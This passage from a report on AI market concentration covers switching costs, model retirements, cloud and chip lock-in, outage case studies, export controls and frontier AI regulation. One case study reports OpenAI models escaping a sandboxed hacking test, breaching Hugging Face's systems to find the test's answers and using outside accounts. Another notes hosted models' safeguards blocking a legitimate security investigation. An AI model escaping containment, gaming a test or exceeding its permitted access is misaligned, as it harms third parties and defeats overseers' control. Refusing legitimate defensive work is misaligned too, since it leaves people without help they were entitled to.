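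Prompts transferred better in other tests. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) moved tuned prompts between 49 pairs of models, and the second model solved more chess puzzles than before in 31 cases and fewer in 16. In *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), prompts tuned for a DeepSeek model usually helped other models too, but by less, and occasionally did worse than the untuned prompt. Reusing a prompt seems to do little damage on average, but a customer can't tell in advance whether its own prompt will do worse, so it has to test.

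An average score isn't enough for that test. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked successive OpenAI models 900 questions, 50 times each. Upgrades that raised the overall score, by as much as 7.3 percentage points, still made answers reliably worse on up to 8.3 percent of the questions. A hospital that looked only at the average could miss a new error in the kind of case it cares about. Customers who stay with the same developer still need to test, since its models change too.

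Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, describe a full migration at Verint, a company whose software answers questions for call center staff. The system handles 5.3 million chats a month in six regions, and it needed a replacement for Claude 3 Haiku, which Anthropic was about to retire. Verint took these steps:

1. It vetted candidates for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in each region, which ruled out many of them.
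2. It dropped models that couldn't reliably produce the required output format, including two open-weight models from OpenAI.
3. It compared the rest with the old model on correctness, speed and how often they declined to answer.
4. It checked their writing style and adjusted prompts where necessary.
5. It chose a combination of models that covered every region and type of file.

Verint ended up with two models, one from Alibaba and one from Amazon. The old prompt worked surprisingly well on both, so most of the effort went into vetting and evaluation. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the first migration at Tursio, another software company, took a couple of months, but a standard procedure cut later ones to a couple of weeks.

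### When a developer retires a model

Developers regularly shut down old models, sometimes with only 60 days' notice. These retirements are a good test of lock-in because customers have to change models anyway, so choosing a rival takes less extra work than usual.

Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched GitHub, the main website for sharing code, for changes that moved applications off retired models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of the changes that named the new model, only 8 percent switched the application to a different provider, 16 percent added a second provider, and roughly 70 percent stayed with the original one.

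The amount of work depended on what the customer had built:

| Type of application | Files changed (median) | Lines of code added (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Agents or tools | 5 | 63 |
| Document search | 7 | 155 |
| Fine-tuned model | 14 | 693 |

Most of these applications stayed with the same provider, so the figures probably understate the work of switching providers. Fine-tuned applications needed the most work because fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new base model. Counting lines of code also leaves out the time people spend on testing and approval. Only 4.5 percent of the messages developers wrote to describe their changes mentioned a set of tests, so many developers may have skipped testing.

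An estimated 82 percent of migrations came after the old model had shut down, although some of those applications were no longer in use. A much smaller share of developers was late when they had more notice. About 14 percent missed the deadline when OpenAI gave a year's notice for one service, compared with 79 to 97 percent for Anthropic models retired on about two months' notice. Some applications failed without anyone noticing, including one for identifying animal breeds that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

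Only 3 percent of the migrations involved an application that already had software for calling several providers, and those migrations were late about as often as the others. Kim's sample consists of public code, much of it from small projects, and large companies may plan better. Still, the results suggest that many customers who could switch in principle would struggle to do so quickly.

### Chat history and memory

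When individuals switch AI assistants, the main thing they lose may be the information the old assistant stored about them. Google has a tool for importing data from other AI platforms into Gemini, and Anthropic has one for importing and exporting Claude's memory. Switching is harder for businesses that build AI agents, because the software that stores agents' memories has no common format, according to *memorywire* (2026).

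Moving the file doesn't guarantee that the new model will use it well. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open-weight models store facts from 48 invented histories and then read each other's records. When the records had a fixed structure, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", swapping models made almost no difference. When the models wrote free-form notes, accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points in one direction and fell by 13 in the other, probably because one model's notes had kept much more of the relevant evidence.

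Poor notes were also hard to repair. Rewriting them did not restore 90 percent of the accuracy the new model reached with its own notes in any of the 48 cases. Going back to the original history reached that level in 34 cases for one of the two directions. Customers who switch should therefore take their full conversations as well as the assistant's summary of them. The EU's right to data portability covers the full conversations.

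Switching providers mid-conversation also carries a small financial penalty. Providers save their processing of a long conversation, so continuing it costs little, but a new provider has to process it all from the beginning. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) moved conversation histories from a DeepSeek model to one of Alibaba's. With a history of 10,000 tokens, the first request to the new provider cost about 13 times as much as staying with the old one. With 200,000 tokens, it cost 26 times as much.

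This cost is tiny in absolute terms. Processing the longest history cost about three US cents at the new provider's list price, and sending it afresh to the old provider would have cost more. The charge could matter to a business moving millions of long conversations at once, but it would rarely influence an individual. The wait might be more noticeable, since the new provider took 71 seconds to start answering. Most of that delay was specific to the service used, because DeepSeek's service took only 4 seconds on the same task.

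### Leaving a cloud provider

Switching is much rarer in cloud computing. The CMA found that under 1 percent of customers in the UK switch each year. At that rate, it would take at least about 70 years for half of today's customers to leave. Some of them are surely satisfied, and a customer can put new work on another cloud without moving its old work. But a rate this low gives a provider little reason to fear losing its existing customers.

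Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, studied the market before the CMA did. In 2023 it identified three main obstacles to switching:

- **Data transfer fees.** Since the largest providers stopped charging departing customers, these mostly affect companies that regularly move data between two clouds.
- **Technical differences.** Each cloud has its own databases, security controls and management tools. A company that has built its software around them has to rewrite parts of it and retrain its staff.
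- **Committed-spend discounts.** Customers get lower prices if they promise to spend a certain amount over several years.

A discount can discourage even a partial move. Suppose a company spends $10 million a year with one cloud provider and has promised to spend at least $9 million in exchange for a discount. If it moves $2 million of work elsewhere, it falls $1 million short of its promise and has to pay the difference. A rival would have to do the $2 million of work for less than $1 million to save the company money. The CMA nevertheless concluded that the discounts did not harm competition, though the fees and technical differences did. Technical differences are probably the hardest of the three to remove, since a provider can waive a fee immediately.

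The choice of cloud also affects the choice of model. Customers can get Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so they can change clouds and keep the model. Google's Gemini is available only through Google. A company that has committed to spend a large amount with one cloud has a reason to prefer the models that cloud sells, even if a model elsewhere is safer.

### Nvidia's CUDA software

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, lets programmers use Nvidia's graphics chips for general calculations. AI software breaks a model's work into many small programs called kernels, for example to multiply large tables of numbers. A kernel written in CUDA runs only on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia also supplies libraries of optimized kernels and tools for finding errors, and many AI engineers have spent their whole careers using them.

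Most developers use a framework such as PyTorch, which chooses suitable kernels for them, instead of writing their own. PyTorch also works with chips from AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in graphics chips, so a simple program may run on AMD's chips with few changes. But developers who have written their own kernels to get the most out of Nvidia's chips have to translate and retune them, and a translated kernel can give correct answers yet run too slowly to be worth using. When a developer rents thousands of chips, even a 20 percent loss of speed could cancel out the savings from a lower price.

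The largest AI companies have shown that they can use chips other than Nvidia's. Google trains Gemini on its own chips. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to one million of Google's. In the same month, OpenAI agreed to buy enough AMD chips to draw six gigawatts of power. Unlike most universities and startups, these companies can afford specialist engineers and buy enough chips to justify the cost of adapting their software.

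So far, rival chips have mostly given Nvidia's business customers more options without taking many sales from Nvidia. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. As with models, demand is growing so fast that a supplier can lose market share and still sell far more than before. Companies that only use AI models through the internet don't have to deal with CUDA, because the model's developer or host chooses the chips.

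### What buyers report in surveys

Surveys show that many consumers use more than one AI assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82 percent used at least two assistants and 53 percent used at least three. Of the 45 people who used Claude, 31 percent had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 9 percent of the 139 who used ChatGPT. The sample was small, and its members were unusually interested in technology, so the general public probably uses fewer assistants.

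Most surveys of businesses come from investors with a stake in the result. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in 2025. Only 11 percent had switched model suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 percent had changed nothing. These figures closely match Kim's GitHub data, which makes them more believable.

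Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed 100 heads of corporate technology in the same year and found that 37 percent used five or more models, up from 29 percent a year earlier. The Azure data are a reason for caution about that figure, because a company can truthfully report using five models when four of them do almost none of the work. For accountability, a better measure would be how much of its work a company could move within a month.

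### Do customers leave after safety incidents?

There is no good evidence that customers switch because of safety incidents. The usage data show how much customers use each model but not why they switch, and the surveys above don't isolate safety incidents as a reason.

Kim's study is the closest evidence on whether customers leave after a failure. When a model was retired, about 7 percent of developers switched provider, both among those who reported that the retirement had broken their application and among those who did not. That suggests customers will forgive a fairly serious failure. But a model that shuts down on an announced date is very different from one that leaks private data or helps a criminal, and customers may partly blame themselves for missing the deadline.

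Safety seems to have more influence before a customer chooses a supplier than afterwards. Verint rejected many models over bias, privacy and licensing before it tested the quality of their answers. Taboga argues that banks, hospitals and public bodies need documented data handling and a supplier they can hold liable, which keeps some of them from using cheaper open-weight models. These precautions mostly protect the buyer, and neither example shows a customer rejecting a model because it was dangerous to outsiders.

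Cloud companies and services like OpenRouter already have the data to test whether customers leave a developer after a safety incident. Researchers could measure how much each customer's use of a developer's models changed after a publicized incident, and compare that with the change for rival models that had no incident. They would also need to separate customers with expensive, fine-tuned applications from those who could leave by changing a few lines of code. If even the customers who could leave easily stayed, switching costs would not be the main reason that unsafe suppliers keep their customers.

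## Case reports of outages, cut-offs and provider collapse

Users can lose a service because it breaks, because the supplier stops selling to them or goes bankrupt, or because their government orders them to stop using it. Attackers can also break into a service that many others depend on. Recent cases show how long recovery took and whether users had a substitute ready.

| Case | Reach | Time to recover | Substitute |
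|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's faulty update, July 2024 | About 8.5 million Windows devices | Hours to ten days | Seldom ready |
| OpenAI outage, December 2024 | ChatGPT's roughly 300 million weekly users, plus business customers | Over 4 hours | Ready only for customers who had prepared |
| Anthropic cuts off Windsurf, June 2025 | A coding tool with over a million users | About six weeks | Partly ready |
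| Amazon Web Services failure, October 2025 | Thousands of companies | 3 to 28 hours, depending on the service | Copies in other regions, for some customers |
| Pentagon removes Claude, 2026 | Classified military networks | About seven months | Not ready at first |
| Breach of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Internal data and credentials, but apparently no public models | Days to contain | An open-weight model for the investigation |
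| Character.AI bankruptcy, October 2026 | Millions of users | Service still running | Other apps, without the users' chats |

### Quick repairs and slow recoveries

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that monitors its customers' computers for attacks. On July 19, 2024, it sent out an update that made Windows machines crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million machines, under 1 percent of all Windows devices, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. But many of those machines were at hospitals and airlines, and Delta alone canceled about 7,000 flights. A firm with 1 percent of a market adds a single point to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, so the risk would not have shown up in an index covering all Windows machines.

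CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Many machines had already crashed and could not download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. About 99 percent of the affected software was back online by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Computers running Linux or macOS kept working, according to the company's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. However, a hospital can't move its Windows programs to those systems within a few hours.

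Few customers left CrowdStrike after its outage. The company told investors it had kept 97 percent of its recurring revenue from existing customers in the quarter ending in October 2024, down less than half a percentage point. It had offered them extra products and more flexible terms, and many were in the middle of long contracts. Even so, this is better evidence than anything from the AI market that a supplier can keep nearly all its business after a very public failure.

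The Amazon Web Services (AWS) failure of October 2025 began when programs could no longer look up the address of DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in the company's Northern Virginia region. AWS runs three independent copies of the program that updates DynamoDB's addresses, so that updates can continue if one fails. Two of the copies interfered with each other and erased the region's address, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia*.

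Engineers found the cause in 50 minutes and restored the address in under three hours, but other AWS services depended on the database, including the system that manages AWS's servers, which used it to keep track of them. When the database returned, so many servers checked in at once that this system stalled, and AWS had no established procedure for restarting it. Servers already running stayed up, but customers had trouble starting new ones until the following afternoon. The disruption lasted about 14.5 hours, though one data analysis service took 28 hours to recover for all its customers.

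Downdetector, a site where people report outages, received more than 17 million reports about the AWS outage. The outage took down the AI search engine Perplexity, and heise online's *AWS Outage* notes that it also took down the messaging app Signal for hours. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, argued afterwards that only a few companies have the infrastructure to run a service like Signal worldwide.

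Some customers had kept copies of their databases in other AWS regions and could still use them, though the copies were not fully up to date. But using another region did not always prevent problems. For about an hour and a half, some customers in every region could not run queries on AWS's data analysis service, because it checked their identity through Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but then wrongly blocked customers from opening or viewing support cases.

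### Failures of AI models

According to OpenAI's incident report, new monitoring software caused the company's outage of December 11, 2024, by overloading the systems that manage its servers. The overload then kept engineers from reaching the controls they needed to remove the software. ChatGPT and the service that businesses use to connect to OpenAI's models were down or badly impaired for over four hours. Business customers with a second developer's model ready could have moved their work to it.

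Fifteen days later, a power failure at a cloud provider's data center took down ChatGPT again. OpenAI kept copies of its databases elsewhere, but switching to them required manual work by the cloud provider. Earlier calculations suggested that putting several AI providers on one cloud removes most of the resilience gained by having several. This outage shows that a developer can also depend on its cloud provider to use its own backups.

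A model can also fail while it appears to be working. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of task. At first it affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, but after a routine change the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. Anthropic's usual tests did not reveal the problem, and the company took weeks to find and fix all three bugs.

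A backup supplier would not have helped much, because customers had no clear signal to switch. Anthropic's use of several kinds of chips also made the bugs harder to diagnose, because the symptoms differed from chip to chip. A diverse supply chain can protect users from a total failure but make partial failures harder to understand.

### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf makes a tool for writing software with AI models, and many of its users preferred Claude. In June 2025 its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save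 it for lasting partners.

Windsurf was only partly prepared. It bought some access to Claude from other companies that host the model, offered Google's Gemini at a discount and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts, which users on its free plan had to do to keep Claude. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, and another startup, Cognition, bought Windsurf. Anthropic restored access about six weeks after the cut.

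Windsurf's supplier, Anthropic, could cut it off at short notice and also sold a competing coding tool. This is the opposite of the usual worry about lock-in, which is that customers can't leave a supplier. A business in Windsurf's position has reason to avoid offending its supplier, so it is less likely to complain publicly about poor safety. However, the same power lets a developer stop serving a customer who misuses its model, although Anthropic's reasons in this case were commercial. Cutting off a customer for misuse works better when the customer can't get an equally good model elsewhere.

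### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the US military's classified networks. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use AI models for any lawful purpose. According to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026), Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack without human intervention. In late February the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation usually reserved for businesses from hostile countries. PBS reported that President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months.

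Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that swapping the model would take minutes but retraining the people who relied on it would take much longer. The whole process took about seven months. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved. The work on Maven, a system that helps the military analyze intelligence, had moved months earlier. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October, according to a BBC report carried by Prensa Libre, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

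The department had no full substitute when the dispute began. Michael said relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake because the leading model changes so often. According to MeriTalk, the department had invited four frontier companies, including OpenAI, xAI and Google, to offer their models to the military. DW reported that the department later signed agreements that excluded Anthropic.

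It is hard to tell how much harm the change did. Michael said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok faster. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Both men had reasons to present the move as a success. One unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. The official mostly blamed missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comment is not strong evidence that the new models are worse.

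The legal position is still unsettled because the Pentagon used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled one designation unlawful. Lin found that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing certain military functions, according to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

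That ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work. Seventeen former officials, including Democratic and Republican appointees, asked the full court to rehear the case. They argued that the decision would let any administration punish a contractor that falls out of favor. Morse (2026), writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing.

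The dispute is good evidence that a large customer with alternatives can enforce its demands, even when leaving takes months. But the Pentagon was demanding fewer restrictions, and Anthropic's limits were meant to protect people other than the customer. Competition made those limits easier to avoid. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the government would have had to accept the limits, do without a frontier model or try to force the company to comply. A supplier with that much power might stop a government from misusing AI, but it could also block uses that elected officials and courts consider legitimate.

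### Character.AI's users and their chats

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, and many users share intimate details with them. Investors once valued the company at over $1 billion. It announced bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after facing lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026).

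A bankrupt company's managers have to raise money for its creditors, and user data may be one of the few valuable things left to sell. If the company promised customers not to transfer their personal data, an American court can approve a sale that breaks the promise only after a hearing and with advice from an independent privacy ombudsman. The 2025 bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe led to a dispute over the sale of its customers' DNA data.

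Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of Character.AI's user chats, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the auction for the platform with a bid of over $32 million. The court must still approve the bid. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the service will keep running and user data will move to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

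Character.AI's users have had almost two months' warning and, so far, uninterrupted service, so in those respects they have fared better than AWS's customers did. But the bankruptcy could expose years of their private conversations to a new owner they did not choose and have never dealt with. Portability can't fully solve this, because the original chats remain with the company after a user takes a copy. A right to delete the data before the sale would be more useful.

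The case also shows a drawback of having many small suppliers. Google or Microsoft could lose money on a chatbot for years without going bankrupt, though either might still close it.

### The Hugging Face breach

Many developers download open-weight models from Hugging Face, so an intruder who altered popular files there could harm many users at once. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that an intruder got into Hugging Face's systems between July 9 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that the intruder was an autonomous AI system, but did not yet know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and were looking for the test's answers.

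The intruder reached some internal datasets and several login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets and states that the company's published software was clean. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and advised its users to replace theirs as a precaution. The models had also used four accounts on other online services. The breach could have been much worse if it had altered popular models on the hub.

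During its investigation, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried leading models that other companies host, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

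Several suppliers' safeguards failed in the same way, so a second hosted model was not a real backup. An open-weight model was a better substitute because it worked under different rules, and it also let Hugging Face keep the stolen credentials on its own machines. But an attacker can use a model without safeguards just as easily. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models, and OpenAI later gave the company access to a program for trusted defenders. Such programs could solve the problem without open weights, as long as defenders join before an emergency.

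OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved and imposed stricter controls that slowed its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had also forced it to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, which describes the wider debate over a pause that followed. Hugging Face also had to clean up after the test, though it had no part in it. It was not OpenAI's customer in that test, so it had no contract to cancel in protest. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the case would raise questions about liability and disclosure.

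### Do large providers fail less often?

A defender of concentration could reply that small providers fail too, but newspapers don't report it. AWS publishes a report on every failure with a broad and significant effect on customers. It lists six in the five years to October 2025, a good record for a company that runs so many services. Five of the six were in Northern Virginia, so risk can be concentrated in one region of a provider as well as in a few providers.

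The October 2025 failure lasted 14.5 hours, or 0.17 percent of a year. A smaller provider that worked 99.5 percent of the time would be down for about 44 hours a year, about three times as long. Its customers would lose more service in total, but mostly at different times from everyone else, so they could often turn to someone whose systems still worked.

No public dataset appears to settle whether large providers are more reliable. Companies define outages differently, and many count a service as available even when it is slow or down for some users. Customers also set up their systems differently. A bank that pays for copies of its systems in three regions will have fewer outages than a startup that keeps everything in one region of the same cloud.

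A supplier's size seems to help most with repairing the fault. AWS had engineers available in the middle of the night who could diagnose an obscure fault within an hour, and CrowdStrike withdrew its update within 90 minutes of its release. But size also made recovery harder, because AWS's servers overwhelmed their own management system and CrowdStrike's customers had millions of machines to fix. A fair comparison would therefore measure how long it took until users could work again, rather than how long the supplier took to correct its mistake.

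### Critical suppliers in finance

Banks have depended on a few technology companies for longer than most AI customers have, and financial regulators have started to supervise those companies directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, lets regulators designate suppliers as critical to the financial system. They consider how many important institutions use a supplier, what they use it for, and how easily they could replace it. The CrowdStrike failure shows that replaceability is a better test of resilience than market share.

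The first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies. It included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, along with data suppliers such as Bloomberg, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. EU regulators can demand information from these companies, inspect them and recommend changes. A company that refuses to cooperate with an inspection can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

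The recommendations are not binding. If a supplier ignores one, regulators can eventually order banks to suspend or stop using that supplier. That threat is hard to carry out when the banks have no alternative, so the regulators' power depends partly on how easily banks can switch. The law also requires banks to assess whether a new contract would make them too dependent on one supplier, and to keep a tested plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function.

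The UK has a similar regime, under which the Treasury chooses the companies and the financial regulators supervise them. A designated company must test how it would handle a serious disruption, report major incidents and assess its own compliance every year. The rules took effect in January 2025, but the Treasury had not yet designated AWS when it failed that October and customers of Lloyds, one of the largest British banks, had trouble using the bank's services. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had still not designated any company, and urged it to include the major providers of AI as well as cloud computing.

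## Government oversight when a few firms hold the frontier

A regulator can watch five companies more closely than it can watch fifty. Governments have acted on this idea in two parts of the AI supply chain. They restrict who can buy the most advanced chips, and some have put legal duties on the developers of the most capable models. So far, concentration has helped oversight of chips much more than oversight of developers.

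### Why chips are easy to control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) compares the inputs to AI and finds computing power the most practical to regulate. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs more than 25 megawatts of electricity even before cooling, which makes it hard to hide. Officials can count chips and write their speed into a rule. Whoever holds a chip can also stop others from using it, which is harder with an algorithm or a trained model because anyone who obtains one can copy it for almost nothing.

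Concentration reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate to restrict access to advanced chips. ASML's EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that can't buy them can't quickly build its own, and the Dutch government decides where ASML may export them. In 2020 TSMC had about 90 percent of the foundry market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Both use American equipment and software, and US law requires a license to export certain chips made with them. Nvidia is an American company, so US export law applies to it directly. A handful of governments can therefore cut a country off from most advanced chips without inspecting any AI developers.

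Sastry and colleagues see the large cloud providers as another useful checkpoint. Most data centers outside China that can train large models belong to a few companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. If these companies had to identify their customers and report very large training runs, a regulator could learn from them who was building frontier models. A 2023 US executive order introduced similar reporting rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

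### Export controls and smuggling

The United States banned sales of the chips most useful for AI to Chinese organizations in October 2022 and tightened the ban a year later. In January 2026 the Commerce Department loosened it by reviewing license applications for certain chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). But in May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that a company with a Chinese parent still needs a license wherever it operates.

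Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries' data centers. The Commerce Department responded with a rule, effective November 19, that restricts exports to data centers providing "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes (*US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*, 2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also now need new licenses, because the department sees a high risk that buyers there will pass chips on (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Companies have 90 days to get the licenses.

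Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be about 1.2 million chips at the power consumption Sastry and colleagues give for H100 systems, or fewer if many are newer models that use more power. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The two figures cover different periods, but both suggest that many restricted chips get past export controls.

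AI chips leak past export controls through the least concentrated part of the supply chain. Nvidia is one company, but its chips pass through many distributors and data centers before anyone uses them. In 2024, US officials began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips. Its deals with Nvidia were reportedly worth $12 billion, and some of those chips may have gone to China. In November 2026, House Democrats asked for records of the investigation, while lawmakers examined whether officials had mishandled it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing in December that computers with Nvidia chips are probably being smuggled, PBS News reported. Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said there was no evidence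 of wrongdoing by the company.

Chinese companies remain far behind in computing capacity despite the smuggling, with about 5 percent of the world's AI total at the end of 2025. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Chinese open-weight models are close behind the leading American models, so chip controls seem to limit how much AI a country can run more than how good its best models are.

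The controls' effect on safety is less clear. The United States has used them mainly against foreign rivals, and no government appears to have withheld chips from a developer for testing its models poorly. Because one government controls so much of the supply, a single policy change can also loosen the restrictions everywhere, as happened in January.

### How many developers the laws cover

The schemes for overseeing frontier developers cover few companies, but they draw the line in different places.

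| Scheme | Who it covers | Number of companies | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that choose to sign | 21, plus xAI for the safety chapter only | None of its own |
| EU AI Act duties for models with "systemic risk" | Developers of the most advanced models offered in the EU | "Small number" | Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or withdrawal of the model |
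| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, with stricter duties above $500 million in revenue | Probably fewer than ten for the stricter duties | $1 million per violation |
| First US government testing agreements, August 2024 | Developers that chose to sign | 2 (OpenAI and Anthropic) | None |

The EU figures come from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing the code is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed. The Act still applies to them if they offer models in the EU, but they have to prove compliance another way. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its maximum fine is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent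 of revenue, which would be about $390 million based on OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

The number of models the EU has to oversee may not stay small. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass it. Sastry and colleagues found that the computing power used to train notable models had doubled about every six months. If that pace continued, the largest training runs would have grown about 64-fold in three years, leaving the threshold far below the frontier. Regulators can raise the threshold to keep their list short, but they would then stop overseeing models that would have counted as frontier a few years earlier.

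Having fewer developers to supervise helps a small regulator. Agence Europe reports that 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety. If they supervised ten developers, each developer would have four people assigned to it. If they had to cover all 47 language model developers that the OECD counted in April 2026, they would have less than one person for each.

The number of companies would matter even more under stricter rules. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already make American companies slow down, with little preparation. It could require them to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Outside auditors working inside each company would check compliance. A more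 ambitious version would cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, as estimated by independent assessors.

In one example with three frontier companies, each company's risk is capped at an average of roughly 1 percent a month. At that rate, the total risk reaches 40 percent after about 17 months. With ten companies, each would have to stay below about 0.3 percent a month to keep the total risk the same. The AI Futures Project calls its inputs highly uncertain, and the calculation assumes that each company adds independent risk. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press the assessors for favorable estimates, and one of only three companies would have plenty of influence.

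### The EU's new enforcement powers

EU rules for developers of the most advanced models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. The Commission says it can now demand information and access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, fine the developer, or ask it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and uses these powers when those are not enough.

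Concentration did not make the large developers cooperative before then. In March, an AI Office official said they had been hesitant to share information, while some smaller developers had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). This is one official's impression, but it contradicts the idea that a few big companies are the easiest to deal with. Developers also have to publish summaries of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that even some of the published summaries did not make clear which models they covered.

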